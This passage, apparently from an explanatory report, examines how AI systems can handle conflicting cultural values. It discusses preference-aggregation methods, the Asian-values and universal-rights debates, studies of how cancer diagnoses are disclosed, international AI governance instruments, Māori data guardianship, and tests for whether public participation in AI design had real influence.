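The same participants also rated criteria for a good response to each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts. The full version includes criteria that contradict each other. The shortened version has up to four criteria per prompt, chosen because they were rated highly and don't conflict with each other.

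One prompt asked about the "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal". Polygyny is the marriage of one man to several women.

| Criterion in the full version | Shortened version |
|---|---|
| Neutral, culturally respectful tone | Kept |
| Verifiable economic advantages, with sources | Kept |
| Assessment of benefits and harms for gender equality | Reduced to a mention |
| Simple analogies to explain the economics | Kept |
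| Only the economic advantages, with no unrequested moral or religious comment | Dropped |
| Islamic context that explains why people accept the practice | Dropped |
| Patriarchal power and drawbacks for women | Dropped |

A model can't both leave out religion and explain the Islamic context, so the shortened version includes neither criterion. It does include analogies, perhaps because hardly anyone objects to them. A Senegalese user might care far more about the religious context than about analogies, but only about 17 people contributed to the average prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shortened version often reflects participants' dominant views.

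Averaging can hide such conflicts because ratings of +8 and −8 cancel out. Even the shortened version can contain a conflict. For a parent who wants to talk to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", it includes instructions to avoid expressing personal opinions and to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones.

To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers, to rank three responses to each of up to 20 prompts: the crowd's favourite from the first study and two rewrites of it. They then scored the responses by how well they met the criteria. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60 percent of pairs. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on 75 percent of pairs with the full criteria and 76 percent with the shortened version.

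The gap between these figures arises because individuals disagree with the crowd. Suppose that for each pair of responses, 70 percent of people share the crowd's preference. A score that matches the crowd on 75 percent of pairs will then match an individual this often:

0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60

Even a score that always matched the crowd would be right for individuals only 70 percent of the time. A developer who reported only the 75 percent would overstate how well the criteria predict what each user wants.

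### When averaging and protecting a minority conflict

When people's preferences conflict, a developer also has to decide how to combine them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods, which reflect different views of what is fair. They include weighting groups by population, weighting them equally, seeking consensus and improving the result for the worst-off group.

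Suppose a hospital's AI assistant serves 700 patients from one community and 300 from another. On a scale from 0 to 10, each community rates three possible defaults for delivering a cancer diagnosis.

| Default | Community of 700 | Community of 300 | Average over all patients | Worst-off community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient first | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 2 |
| Tell the family first | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 4 |
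| Ask each patient on admission | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 |

If the hospital maximises the average rating, it will tell the patient first. If it protects the worst-off community, it will ask each patient, which lowers the average by only 0.2 points and raises the smaller community's rating from 2 to 6.

Protecting the worst-off works only if both communities use the scale in the same way. Suppose people in the smaller one feel just as strongly but give ratings half as high, so the three defaults get 1, 4.5 and 3. The lowest rating for each default across the two communities is then 1, 4 and 3, so the hospital would tell the family first, although nobody's values have changed. It can avoid this by dividing each community's ratings by the rating of its favourite option. The lowest results become 0.22, 0.44 and 0.67, so the hospital would ask each patient, whether or not the smaller community's ratings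 are halved. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) develops a similar idea, comparing a shared policy with the best that each group could get.

Kirk and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in PRISM. They repeatedly drew panels of 100 people from the American sample, let each panel choose the model it rated highest, and checked how others rated that model. The models chosen by all-white panels tended to get lower ratings from non-white Americans than the models chosen by representative panels, but higher ratings from Americans as a whole, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred an all-white panel.

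To notice this, a developer needs to know which group each rating came from. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this information is often missing. A developer may need it even to find the policy with the highest average across different types of user.

The developer also has to decide whose preferences to collect when its budget is too small to ask everyone enough questions. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that giving a group extra weight can direct more of the budget to that group. But if the developer's formula penalises inequality strongly enough, the extra weight makes no difference, and the best plan is the one that does most for the worst-off group.

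### One default or many

A single shared default, like the one OpenAI updated in its 2025 exercise, is the easiest to explain and test. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, which users and developers can change. A model may infer a preferred tone from context, but a user who wants it to be less objective has to say so explicitly. This structure can represent the "unless otherwise asked" conditions that PRISM participants wrote. However, many users never change a setting, so the default still determines what most of them get.

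Regional defaults help most when countries differ greatly. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 60 percent of people in one and 40 percent in the other want the patient told first. A shared default suits half of all users, while separate defaults suit 60 percent. If the shares were 90 and 10 percent, separate defaults would suit 90 percent. Zhang and colleagues found wide variation inside all five countries, which suggests that the gain would be small for many values.

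Developers have made little use of these options so far. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet applied the newer methods for handling conflicting preferences to widely available models. OpenAI said in 2025 that later work could define several defaults based on different value systems. A business can already create its own regional version by giving the model instructions. Hospitals in Munich and Nanjing could give the same model different disclosure rules, but managers would choose those rules, and patients might have no say.

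Personalisation avoids assuming that everyone in a country holds the same values. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) uses the term "steerable pluralism" for models that adopt the values a user chooses. Training a separate model for each user isn't practical, because one person supplies too little data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a common shortcut, in which a model learns a few patterns of preference from all users and then estimates each user's mix of them. From a few choices by each patient, the model might infer that one wants blunt facts and another wants her family involved. This method may miss a preference that few other users share.

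In the instructions Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, about 12 percent of people asked for some kind of customisation, and 1 percent rejected it. Personalisation requires data about users, which many Germans in Meta's 2023 forum didn't want chatbots to use without permission. It also serves whoever is using the system. If the patient sets the assistant to message only her, her son has no settings of his own.

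A model can also present several views in one response, which researchers call Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of opinions that a society considers acceptable. This suits questions such as whether a basic income would help the economy, where many CoVal participants wanted arguments on both sides. It is less useful when the assistant has to act, as in the hospital case, where it must message either the patient or her son first. With distribution matching, the model gives each view as often as people in the population hold it. That could help a researcher simulate a survey, but in the hospital the assistant would be choosing at random who hears the diagnosis.

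Safety rules affect all of these approaches. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that a rule can remove a view from a response that presents several, or stop users from steering the model towards it. It recommends that researchers report what they ruled out, who decided, and whether the rule affects some populations more than others. For example, a ban on presenting polygyny as acceptable would change few conversations in Germany, but in rural Senegal it could exclude a view that many users hold.

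## Deciding which differences AI rules should accommodate

Even a perfect survey of rural Senegal would show only how many people accept polygyny, and a developer would still have to decide whether its model should present the practice as acceptable. A common answer is that, because cultures disagree, an AI system should follow the values of the place where it is used, such as Senegalese values in Senegal and German values in Germany.

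*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) says that pluralistic alignment in AI research similarly starts from the view that no single set of human values is "correct", so designers should accommodate the differences. But the paper also objects to "systematic injustice" in the same passage, and presumably that objection holds even where most people accept the injustice.

### Testing the argument for local values

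Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Cultures disagree about how AI should behave.
2. No culture's view is better supported than any other's.
3. People ought to respect the values of other cultures.
4. Therefore, each AI system should follow the values of the place where people use it.

The first premise is true, but the second doesn't follow from it. Some moral disagreements rest on factual ones. Many families hide a cancer diagnosis because they expect the truth to harm the patient. Hu and colleagues cite a review of 23 studies in which telling patients did not lower their overall quality of life. Fully informed patients also had considerably more vitality. Families may be readier to tell patients who are already coping well, so this doesn't prove that the truth helps. But evidence can count for or against the families' fear, so one view of disclosure can be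 better supported than another.

Better evidence wouldn't end every dispute, because two people who agree on all the consequences can still disagree about how much a patient's independence matters. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises the idea that moral disagreements all result from misunderstanding or too little time to think. But even if a disagreement is permanent, one side can still be wrong. For example, the fact that people argued about slavery for centuries doesn't make the slaveholders' position any more justified.

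The conclusion also assumes that a place has one set of values. *To Tell or Not to Tell* (Lou and Liu, 2022) surveyed 571 older adults in Shanghai about disclosing a critical illness and found three types of preference. About a third wanted control over their own diagnosis and respected other people's right to know theirs, while half held conflicting values. A model that followed "the values of Shanghai" would have to favor some of these preferences over others. If it followed the majority, it would often disadvantage people who already have little power, such as a wife who never wanted her husband to marry again.

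The third premise has a logical problem. In *Morality* (1972), the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed people who hold that "right" only means "right for a given society" and conclude that no society should interfere with another. The duty not to interfere is itself a universal claim, so they contradict themselves. A relativist can reply that tolerance is a value of her own society, but then she has no argument against a company whose culture approves of exporting its values. A universal principle, such as a people's right to take part in decisions about its own language, would protect small cultures better.

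Two better reasons to let AI rules vary are that local people know things outsiders don't and that they have to live with the results. These reasons support giving people a say over their own affairs, but not letting a majority or a government decide for people who had no say.

### The "Asian values" debate

In the 1990s, some Asian leaders made a similar argument about human rights. Lee Kuan Yew, who had led Singapore for three decades, and Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, said that Asian societies put family, order and community ahead of individual freedom, and that Western governments should stop pressing their own idea of rights on Asia. Supporters also credited these values with the region's rapid economic growth.

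In the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, Asian governments accepted that human rights are universal but asked others to bear in mind "national and regional particularities". About 110 Asian and Pacific non-governmental organisations, which had met in the same city just beforehand, also supported cultural pluralism but refused to tolerate cultural practices that violate universal rights, including women's rights. A developer looking for an Asian view that spring would have heard different answers from the governments and from these organisations.

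The economist Amartya Sen replied to the leaders in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). He argued that no single set of values covers Asia, which has about 60 percent of the world's people. He pointed to Asian defenders of tolerance such as the Indian emperor Akbar, who supported religious freedom in the 1590s while the Inquisition was persecuting heretics in Europe. Confucius advised officials to tell their ruler the truth even if it offended him, and Western thinkers such as Plato and Augustine valued order and discipline as much as any Confucian. Sen also found little statistical evidence that authoritarian government speeds up economic growth.

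Sen argued that every large tradition contains arguments for freedom and arguments for obedience, so a leader who presents only one set is making a political choice. He didn't claim that ancient Asian thinkers were modern liberals, and his argument doesn't show what most people in Asia want today. Finding that out takes surveys and conversations. If a ministry tells a developer that the country's citizens care little about privacy, the developer should ask how the ministry knows, and whether citizens who disagree can safely say so.

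### Universal rights and overlapping consensus

Defenders of universal human rights usually start from the Universal Declaration of 1948. Forty-eight countries voted for it, none voted against and eight abstained. Its drafters included Peng Chun Chang of China, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Hansa Mehta of India. Mehta had "all men" changed to "all human beings". But much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. In 1947, the board of the American Anthropological Association had warned that the declaration might express only the values of Western Europe and America, but in 1999 the association adopted its own declaration supporting human rights.

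The philosopher Iason Gabriel applies this debate to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He borrows John Rawls's idea that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about how to live. Even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone else with evidence and reason, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people can accept for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which lasts only as long as neither side is strong enough to break it.

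The philosopher Charles Taylor made a similar proposal for human rights in a 1996 essay. He thought people could agree on how to treat each other while disagreeing about why. For example, some Thai Buddhists support democracy and human rights because of their commitment to non-violence, without sharing the Western picture of the individual. Taylor added that countries could also give a shared norm different legal forms.

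Gabriel gives three reasons for seeking global principles instead of letting each society follow its own. Some oppressive practices have wide local support, decent societies can still come into conflict with each other, and advanced AI may be as hard to divide by country as the internet. Human rights are his leading candidate, partly because thinkers have defended them from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But he notes that rights against violence, which most people accept, leave many design questions open, and that rights to goods such as health care would give designers more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat people, so it is unclear what they require of a chatbot.

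He concludes that it may be too early to speak of a consensus on AI, because most of the guidelines come from rich countries and their shared wording can hide disagreements. A real consensus would have to include people from many cultures, give concrete guidance and last after people had seen the principles in practice. An organiser could test the last condition by asking participants whether they still agreed after using the system for six months.

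### One principle in several forms

Ethical pluralism allows more variation. The philosopher Charles Ess (2006) argued that people can share an ethical norm and still interpret and apply it differently. He saw privacy as one such norm. Germany protects personal data as part of individual dignity, while several Asian countries introduced data protection partly because online trade depended on it.

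A vague norm can excuse almost anything, so a designer can write down what the norm protects and check each local practice against it. For example, if the norm is that patients control information about their own health, a doctor may tell a patient her diagnosis directly, or the patient's daughter may tell her over several days because the patient asked for that. Hiding the diagnosis from a patient who keeps asking about it would violate the norm.

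Some conflicts will remain after this test. *Positive Alignment* (2026) rejects both a single doctrine for everyone and complete relativism, and concludes that designers have to make a moral choice when values are fundamentally opposed. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws on Isaiah Berlin, Williams and Rawls to argue that AI systems should keep such conflicts visible. A hospital's assistant would fail this standard if it told the son that families should hear first and then told his mother that patients should. Both would feel that the assistant shared their values, without learning that they disagreed with each other.

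### Ubuntu, Confucian and decolonial criticisms

Some critics think AI ethics starts from the wrong idea of what a person is. Ubuntu, a family of ideas from sub-Saharan Africa, holds that "a person is a person through other persons". In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), the technologist Sabelo Mhlambi argues that Western thought made rationality the mark of a person and that AI has inherited this view. If relationships make people who they are, damage to a relationship is a harm in itself. The invented lender's app, for example, copies a borrower's contacts. The borrower ticked a consent box, but her sister didn't, and the lender's calls to the sister about the debt may damage their relationship. A rule that requires only the borrower's consent would not address that harm.

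Communities also harm their members, and a family can use harmony as a reason to silence a daughter. In the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's version of Ubuntu, harmony requires people to care about each other's welfare as well as to see themselves as a group, so peace that rests on fear doesn't count as harmony.

Confucian critics object that lists of principles barely address the duties that come with roles, such as what a son owes his mother, or whether technology makes people better at fulfilling them. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong has proposed judging technologies partly by their effect on harmony. The *Analects* distinguishes harmony from sameness, so harmony leaves room for disagreement. On this view, an assistant that delivers a diagnosis efficiently might still do harm by sparing the son a conversation that would have taught him how to look after his mother.

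Roles can also be unequal, as in the family whose eldest uncle forbade disclosure. The political theorist Joseph Chan has argued that Confucians can accept human rights as a fallback when relationships break down. A patient might rarely need to insist on her right to know, but she would have it if her relatives stopped acting in her interest.

Decolonial critics are more concerned with power than with personhood. *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, describes companies that test systems in countries with weak legal protection and rely on badly paid workers there to label data. A better list of principles would change little if the same companies stayed in control. This argument treats exploitation as wrong everywhere, so it is not relativist. Its weakness is that it deals more with who should decide than with what they should decide, and transferring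 control to a local elite may not help a market trader. None of these writers has a mandate to speak for Africa or China either. A team can use their work to decide what to ask people there, but not to predict the answers.

### Who should hear a grave diagnosis

The hospital case can test these positions, because researchers have studied it for decades. For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in Los Angeles County and described to them a patient whose cancer had spread and could not be cured.

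| Group (200 people each) | The doctor should tell the patient about the cancer | The patient should decide about life support |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 88% | 60% |
| European American | 87% | 65% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 28% |

At least 90 percent of every group thought the doctor should tell the family. The groups disagreed only about whether to tell the patient as well.

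These differences are large, yet a separate rule for each group would have achieved little. A hospital that told every patient would have gone against the views of about 226 of the 800 people. Following the majority in each group would have changed the rule only for Korean Americans and reduced that number to about 214. The hospital would have had to treat patients differently by ethnicity to satisfy 12 more people.

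Opinions also varied within the groups. Among Korean Americans, 25 percent of those aged 81 or over favoured telling the patient, compared with 52 percent of younger respondents. Among Mexican Americans, 83 percent of those who used more English and had more contact with English-speaking Americans favoured it, compared with 60 percent of the rest.

Blackhall and colleagues asked about an imaginary patient, but later research suggests people want something different for themselves. For *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice*, Li, Walker and Nie (2025) interviewed 36 patients, relatives and medical staff in Beijing and Tianjin. Most thought, as carers, that patients did better when the family controlled the information, but wanted to know and to decide when they thought of themselves as patients. They explained that they personally were strong enough to take the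 news.

One of these patients had leukaemia, but her husband told her only that she had "some problems". She turned down a bone marrow transplant during successive courses of treatment because she thought she didn't need it, and accepted it when she learned the truth, more than a year after her diagnosis. Cases like hers may be over-represented in the study, because Li and colleagues interviewed only patients who already knew their diagnosis, to avoid revealing one by accident. This excluded anyone who still didn't know and was content.

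Another paper called *To Tell or Not to Tell* (Ghoshal, Salins and colleagues, 2019) found the same divide at a cancer hospital in India. Of 250 patients, 81 percent wanted to know the full name of their illness. Of 250 carers, mostly from other families, only 34 percent wanted the patient they cared for to know it. For life expectancy, the figures were 73 and 9 percent. Some families stopped patients from taking part, so the study probably missed many who knew little about their illness. Even so, a hospital that asked only relatives would get a very poor idea of what patients want.

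Patients can also want to know about their illness without wanting to make the decisions about it. More than half of the Indian patients said that knowing the future course of their illness would not affect decisions, because their family made all of them.

Practice can also change quickly. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90 percent of American doctors did not tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97 percent had a policy of telling them. This apparent Western tradition of telling patients is about 50 years old, and a machine built to follow American medical custom in 1961 would have been out of date by 1979.

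### A rule that lets patients choose who is told

Blackhall and colleagues recommended asking patients whether they want to receive information and make decisions themselves, or would rather leave both to their family. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Lisbon on the Rights of the Patient* supports this approach. It gives patients the right not to be informed if they explicitly ask, and the right to choose who is informed on their behalf. A hospital could turn this approach into six instructions for its staff and its AI assistant.

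1. **Ask everyone before the test.** If staff put the same questions to every patient, whatever their nationality, the questions themselves don't hint at bad news.
2. **Ask in private.** CancerNetwork describes a young ultra-Orthodox Jewish mother with advanced cancer whose family wanted doctors to tell only her husband. When her relatives were out of the room, she repeatedly told a junior doctor that she wanted to know. A patient who needs an interpreter should have one from outside the family.
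3. **Separate knowing from deciding.** The patient says how much she wants to know, who should hear first and who should take part in decisions. She might choose "tell me", "tell us together", "let my son tell me in stages" or "tell only my son".
4. **Let her change her mind.** If she later asks the assistant whether she has cancer, it neither denies the diagnosis nor announces it. It calls a doctor, who asks what she wants to know now.
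5. **Keep exceptions narrow.** Under the Declaration, doctors may withhold information when there is good reason to think it would seriously endanger the patient's life or health. A doctor, not the assistant or a relative, should make this judgement, record the reason and set a date to review it. The patient's right not to know also ends where another person's life depends on her knowing.
6. **Check refusals.** If a patient who chose not to know turns down an important treatment, a doctor asks whether she wants more information before treating her refusal as final.

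Hospitals in different countries could vary who breaks the news, which relatives are present, and the wording and pace. But they could not let relatives choose for a patient who is able to choose for herself, or let the assistant lie to her.

This rule isn't neutral, because it makes the patient's wishes final even when she chooses to let her family decide. Someone who thinks the decision belongs to the family will object to that. The best defence is that patients lose less under this rule. A patient who wants her family to take charge can have that, whereas under a family-first rule, a patient who wants to know her diagnosis may never find out. Such patients are probably common in China, where most patients want to know but half of the relatives in the studies that Hu and colleagues cite concealed the diagnosis.

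A mother may also say "tell my son" only because he expects it, and asking her in private reduces this pressure without removing it. Some patients may find the questions frightening, so the hospital should first test them with former patients from several communities. The hospital also has to comply with local law. China's Civil Code lets doctors inform close relatives when telling the patient would be "inappropriate". A Chinese hospital could interpret this to include patients who have asked not to know, if its lawyers agree.

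### How international bodies handle variation

Governments have adopted several documents that try to combine common principles with local choice.

- **UNESCO**, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021.
- **ASEAN**, an association of Southeast Asian countries, issued its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024.
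- **The African Union** endorsed its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in July 2024.
- **The UN General Assembly** set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

None of them creates binding rules for companies.

| Instrument | What may vary | What should not vary | Who had a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | Laws, institutions, priorities | Respect for human rights and dignity; no social scoring or mass surveillance | 24 appointed experts, a public consultation, then governments |
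| ASEAN guide | How companies and governments apply it, and whether they do | Seven recommended principles, including fairness and human-centricity | Governments and technology companies |
| African Union strategy | National strategies and their timing | Human rights, inclusion and African priorities as guiding principles | Governments, experts and participants in online consultations |
| UN Global Dialogue | Everything, since it makes no rules | Nothing so far | Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations |

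UNESCO's text sets the firmest limits. It rules out mass surveillance and social scoring, which rates people's general behaviour, and advises that people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI. To help countries apply the text, UNESCO developed a Readiness Assessment Methodology. A national team consults local groups and answers questions about the country's laws, society and culture, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure. Every country answers the same questions and receives recommendations based on its answers. In a regional position paper for the UN Dialogue (Globethics, 2026), the endorsing organisations call for the method to become a common diagnostic tool. The assessment can show that a country lacks a data protection law or has little data in its own languages, but it doesn't measure what people there want from AI. A team that works with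 the government may also be reluctant to criticise its surveillance.

The ASEAN guide leaves far more to companies. They decide how closely people should supervise a system based on how likely and severe any harm would be. Reuters reported in October 2023 that officials had sent a draft to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment, and that the draft asked companies to consider cultural differences. This flexibility suits a region whose countries have very different political systems. But a company that wants to consider culture still needs to know whose account of it to use, and managers may accept the government's, which was Sen's worry about the 1990s.

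The African Union's strategy responds to some of the decolonial criticism. It calls for an Africa-centred approach, with more local data, skills and computing power, so that African countries don't merely import systems built elsewhere. But it covers 55 member states with perhaps 2,000 languages, so claims about "African values" need as much local checking as claims about "Asian values" did. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA works at a smaller scale and has teams consult the people a particular system affects.

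### The UN Dialogue of 2026

The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* is open to every member state, unlike meetings of the G7 or the OECD. At its opening, Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much common ground there was on human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars, compares the written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI "grounded in international human rights law". The statement from the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and those from Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. The scholars conclude that the issue divides governments and that access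 to AI is the one theme that could produce commitments. But the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, listed human rights among four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

Neither conclusion is secure. A government may leave rights out of a short statement because it wants to talk about computing power, and most members of the Group of 77 had endorsed UNESCO's text, which puts human rights first. But the co-chairs' summary records what two ambassadors observed, and governments did not have to agree to its wording. A better test would be whether governments accept specific limits. Five civil society coalitions proposed several limits in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), including bans or moratoriums on biometric mass surveillance and harmful social scoring.

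More than half of the written suggestions sent before the meeting came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other stakeholder group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But at the meeting in Geneva, the five coalitions found that women and Indigenous Peoples were under-represented and that participants from outside government had few chances to engage directly with governments.

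Discussion of culture focused mainly on language. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 2*, delegates from small countries, including Estonia, warned that systems trained mostly on English could erode national languages. But a government that defends its national language against English may neglect smaller languages at home. The Dialogue is also open to civil society organisations, so speakers of those languages could raise the problem themselves at the next session, in New York in May 2027.

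### Te Hiku Media and Māori language data

A community can also hold authority itself. Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five local iwi, or tribes. It had decades of recordings of native speakers and wanted software to transcribe them. In 2018, it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used these recordings to build Māori speech recognition.

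An American company offered to buy the data, but Te Hiku refused. It sees itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and shares them under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Projects may differ in purpose and technique, but they must benefit Māori people and have permission to use the data. Te Hiku consulted elders and the speakers whose voices it recorded. New Zealand's schools once punished children for speaking Māori, which helps to explain the caution. Many Māori families then lost the language, and they might now have to buy it back as a commercial product.

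An ordinary privacy rule would let each speaker decide about her own recording. But a language model can learn a language from the recordings of a few thousand consenting people, and the resulting model affects everyone who speaks it. The community therefore has a claim that individual consent doesn't cover, which is consistent with Mhlambi's argument. The five coalitions at the UN Dialogue also called for communities to have rights over how others use and reuse their data.

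Te Hiku doesn't represent all Māori. A speaker from another iwi might prefer an open dataset that any developer could use, because it might bring the Māori language to more products. The licence doesn't stop her from recording her own voice for such a project. The community's authority covers only the pooled recordings, so it wouldn't justify letting relatives decide what a Māori patient may know about her own illness.

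The licence also binds only those who ask for the data. When OpenAI released its Whisper speech recognition model in 2022, Te Hiku's staff criticised the company for training it on Māori speech from the web without the consent of Māori communities. A licence can't recover recordings that a developer has already copied from elsewhere.

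## Checking whether participants had any influence

Te Hiku could turn down an offer for its recordings, but most people whom AI companies consult can only decline to take part. A company could hold a forum, do what it had already planned and then announce that the public had helped to decide. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against such "participation-washing". They give the example of city planning, where some authorities require workshops with residents before they approve a project. Planners may hold the workshop to get the permit and ignore what residents say.

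### The charge of token participation

Participation can lend authority to decisions that participants never controlled. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of British administrators in 1920s Africa, who governed through local chiefs whose standing made colonial rule look legitimate. A company's forum is far less coercive, but Birhane and colleagues argue that it can't stand in for democratic politics. Its participants have only the influence the company grants them, without the right citizens have to hold lawmakers to account.

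*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examined how much influence participants had in 80 AI projects that used participatory methods, drawing on the projects' research papers and interviews with 12 of the researchers who wrote them. All 80 projects let people shape the user interface. Only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them influence the model itself, for example which features it used. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 asked only once.

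None of the 80 projects let participants decide against using AI. This is partly because Delgado and colleagues included only papers that described the design of an AI system. If residents had persuaded a council not to buy one, there would probably have been no such paper to include.

### Why general-purpose models are harder

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far communities can shape a general-purpose model such as GPT-4. One reason is that a few companies control these models and have little incentive to share that control. Another is that people know most about particular settings, while the model has to work in all of them. A teacher can say what an AI tutor would do to her classroom, but she has much less to go on when asked whether a language model should prioritize being respectful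 or conveying clear intentions.

Their remedy is to move decisions closer to where people use the model. In one of their hypothetical cases, patient organisations pool recordings of different accents and dialects to improve a tool that takes notes during medical appointments, and choose which risks auditors should check. Patients and staff at each clinic then decide whether they want the tool. This would give them real power to refuse it, but the developer of the underlying model would still choose its training data, and the clinic would inherit any faults that further training didn't remove. The patient organisations would also need money and staff for this work.

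### Whether a little consultation is better than none

Some researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended modest efforts. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of people's time, but called this "better than nothing". People don't need power over a product to point out a mistake in it. The STELA participant who noticed that a chatbot had left out the poor services for Black schools did so in a short discussion. The model that Huang and colleagues trained on the public's principles was less biased than the standard one, although participants had no say in whether anyone would use it.

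Delgado and colleagues reply that some participation is worse than none. It can take people's time for somebody else's benefit, strengthen those who already dominate a community, or replace a process that would have given people more power.

Both sides can be right about the same forum, because a company can use it both to correct a mistake and to make an unpopular decision look acceptable. An experiment could measure each effect. Suppose a company has 40 design decisions to make. It writes down its plan for each, sends 20 chosen at random to a public forum and leaves the rest to its staff. If it later departs from its plan on nine of the decisions sent to the forum and two of the others, the public probably had an influence. If the figures are five and four, most of the changes would probably have happened anyway. The company should also record what each change cost, since it concedes little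 by adopting only free suggestions.

To test whether the forum makes decisions look legitimate, the company could announce a decision that the forum did not change. Half of its users would read only the decision, and the other half would also read that the company had consulted the public. If the second half accepted the decision more readily, that would support the critics' view.

Participants' satisfaction isn't enough to show that they had any influence. Ovadya's *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI* reports that 82 percent of participants in Meta's 2022 forum on the metaverse would recommend the format for the company's future decisions, but people can enjoy a discussion and think it well run even if nothing comes of it.

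### Six questions about a process

Few companies will run such experiments, so outsiders usually have to judge a process from its records. They can ask six questions.

1. What was open to change? Before anyone meets, the organiser should list the decisions that participants can affect and those it has already made.
2. Who could refuse? Participants have more power if they, or someone who answers to them, can stop or delay a decision.
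3. Can an outsider trace each proposal to a decision? A public log should show what the organiser accepted or rejected, who decided and why. A hospital's log might read: "Ask about disclosure in private: accepted for wards, rejected for the emergency department, which has no private room."
4. Did participants check how the organiser interpreted their words? Translators, analysts and language models can all change the meaning of a comment on its way to becoming a rule. Participants should see the final wording while there is still time to correct it.
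5. Did the system's behaviour change? Testers can give it the same prompts before and after, because a new sentence in a policy may have no effect.
6. Did the organiser repeat the process? It should report back to the same people and ask them again.

The answers can be placed on a scale that the American planning expert Sherry Arnstein devised for city programmes. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks participation by how much power it gives people. On the bottom two rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials try to win people over or change their attitudes. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), which Arnstein called tokenism, officials may listen to people or appoint a few as advisers but keep the right to decide. On the top three, people negotiate decisions with officials (partnership), hold a majority or a veto (delegated power), or run the programme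 themselves (citizen control).

The first two questions largely determine the rung. If only the company can refuse a proposal, the process can't rise above placation, however good its records are. The other questions help show whether a consultation was sincere. A higher rung doesn't guarantee a fairer result, because a community that runs its own programme can still ignore a minority.

The table compares three company exercises with Masakhane, a community that works on machine translation for African languages. Birhane and colleagues describe how more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised the community themselves, without assigned roles.

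| Question | Meta's 2023 forum | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 exercise | Masakhane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to change | Principles for chatbots | Principles for a test model | Wording of the Model Spec | Aims, data, methods |
| Power to refuse | Meta | The researchers | OpenAI | Members |
| Traceable decisions | Broad areas only | Mostly, through a stated cut-off | Mostly, with reasons for refusals | Public agendas, put to a vote |
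| Interpretation checked by participants | None reported | None reported | No | Members interpreted the data |
| Behaviour changed | Meta says so, without a published test | Yes, less bias in tests | Rules changed, mainly to clarify | Members built and tested systems |
| Repeated | Other countries and questions | None reported | Many returned for a related task | Continuing work |
| Rung | Consultation | Consultation | Consultation | Citizen control |

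The company exercises are on the same rung but differ in how easily outsiders can criticise them. OpenAI explained why it refused two proposals, so outsiders can dispute its reasons. Masakhane's members control their project but not what happens to its results. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could use the project's data and tools in their products and profit more than the speakers of its languages do.

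### What Meta says it changed

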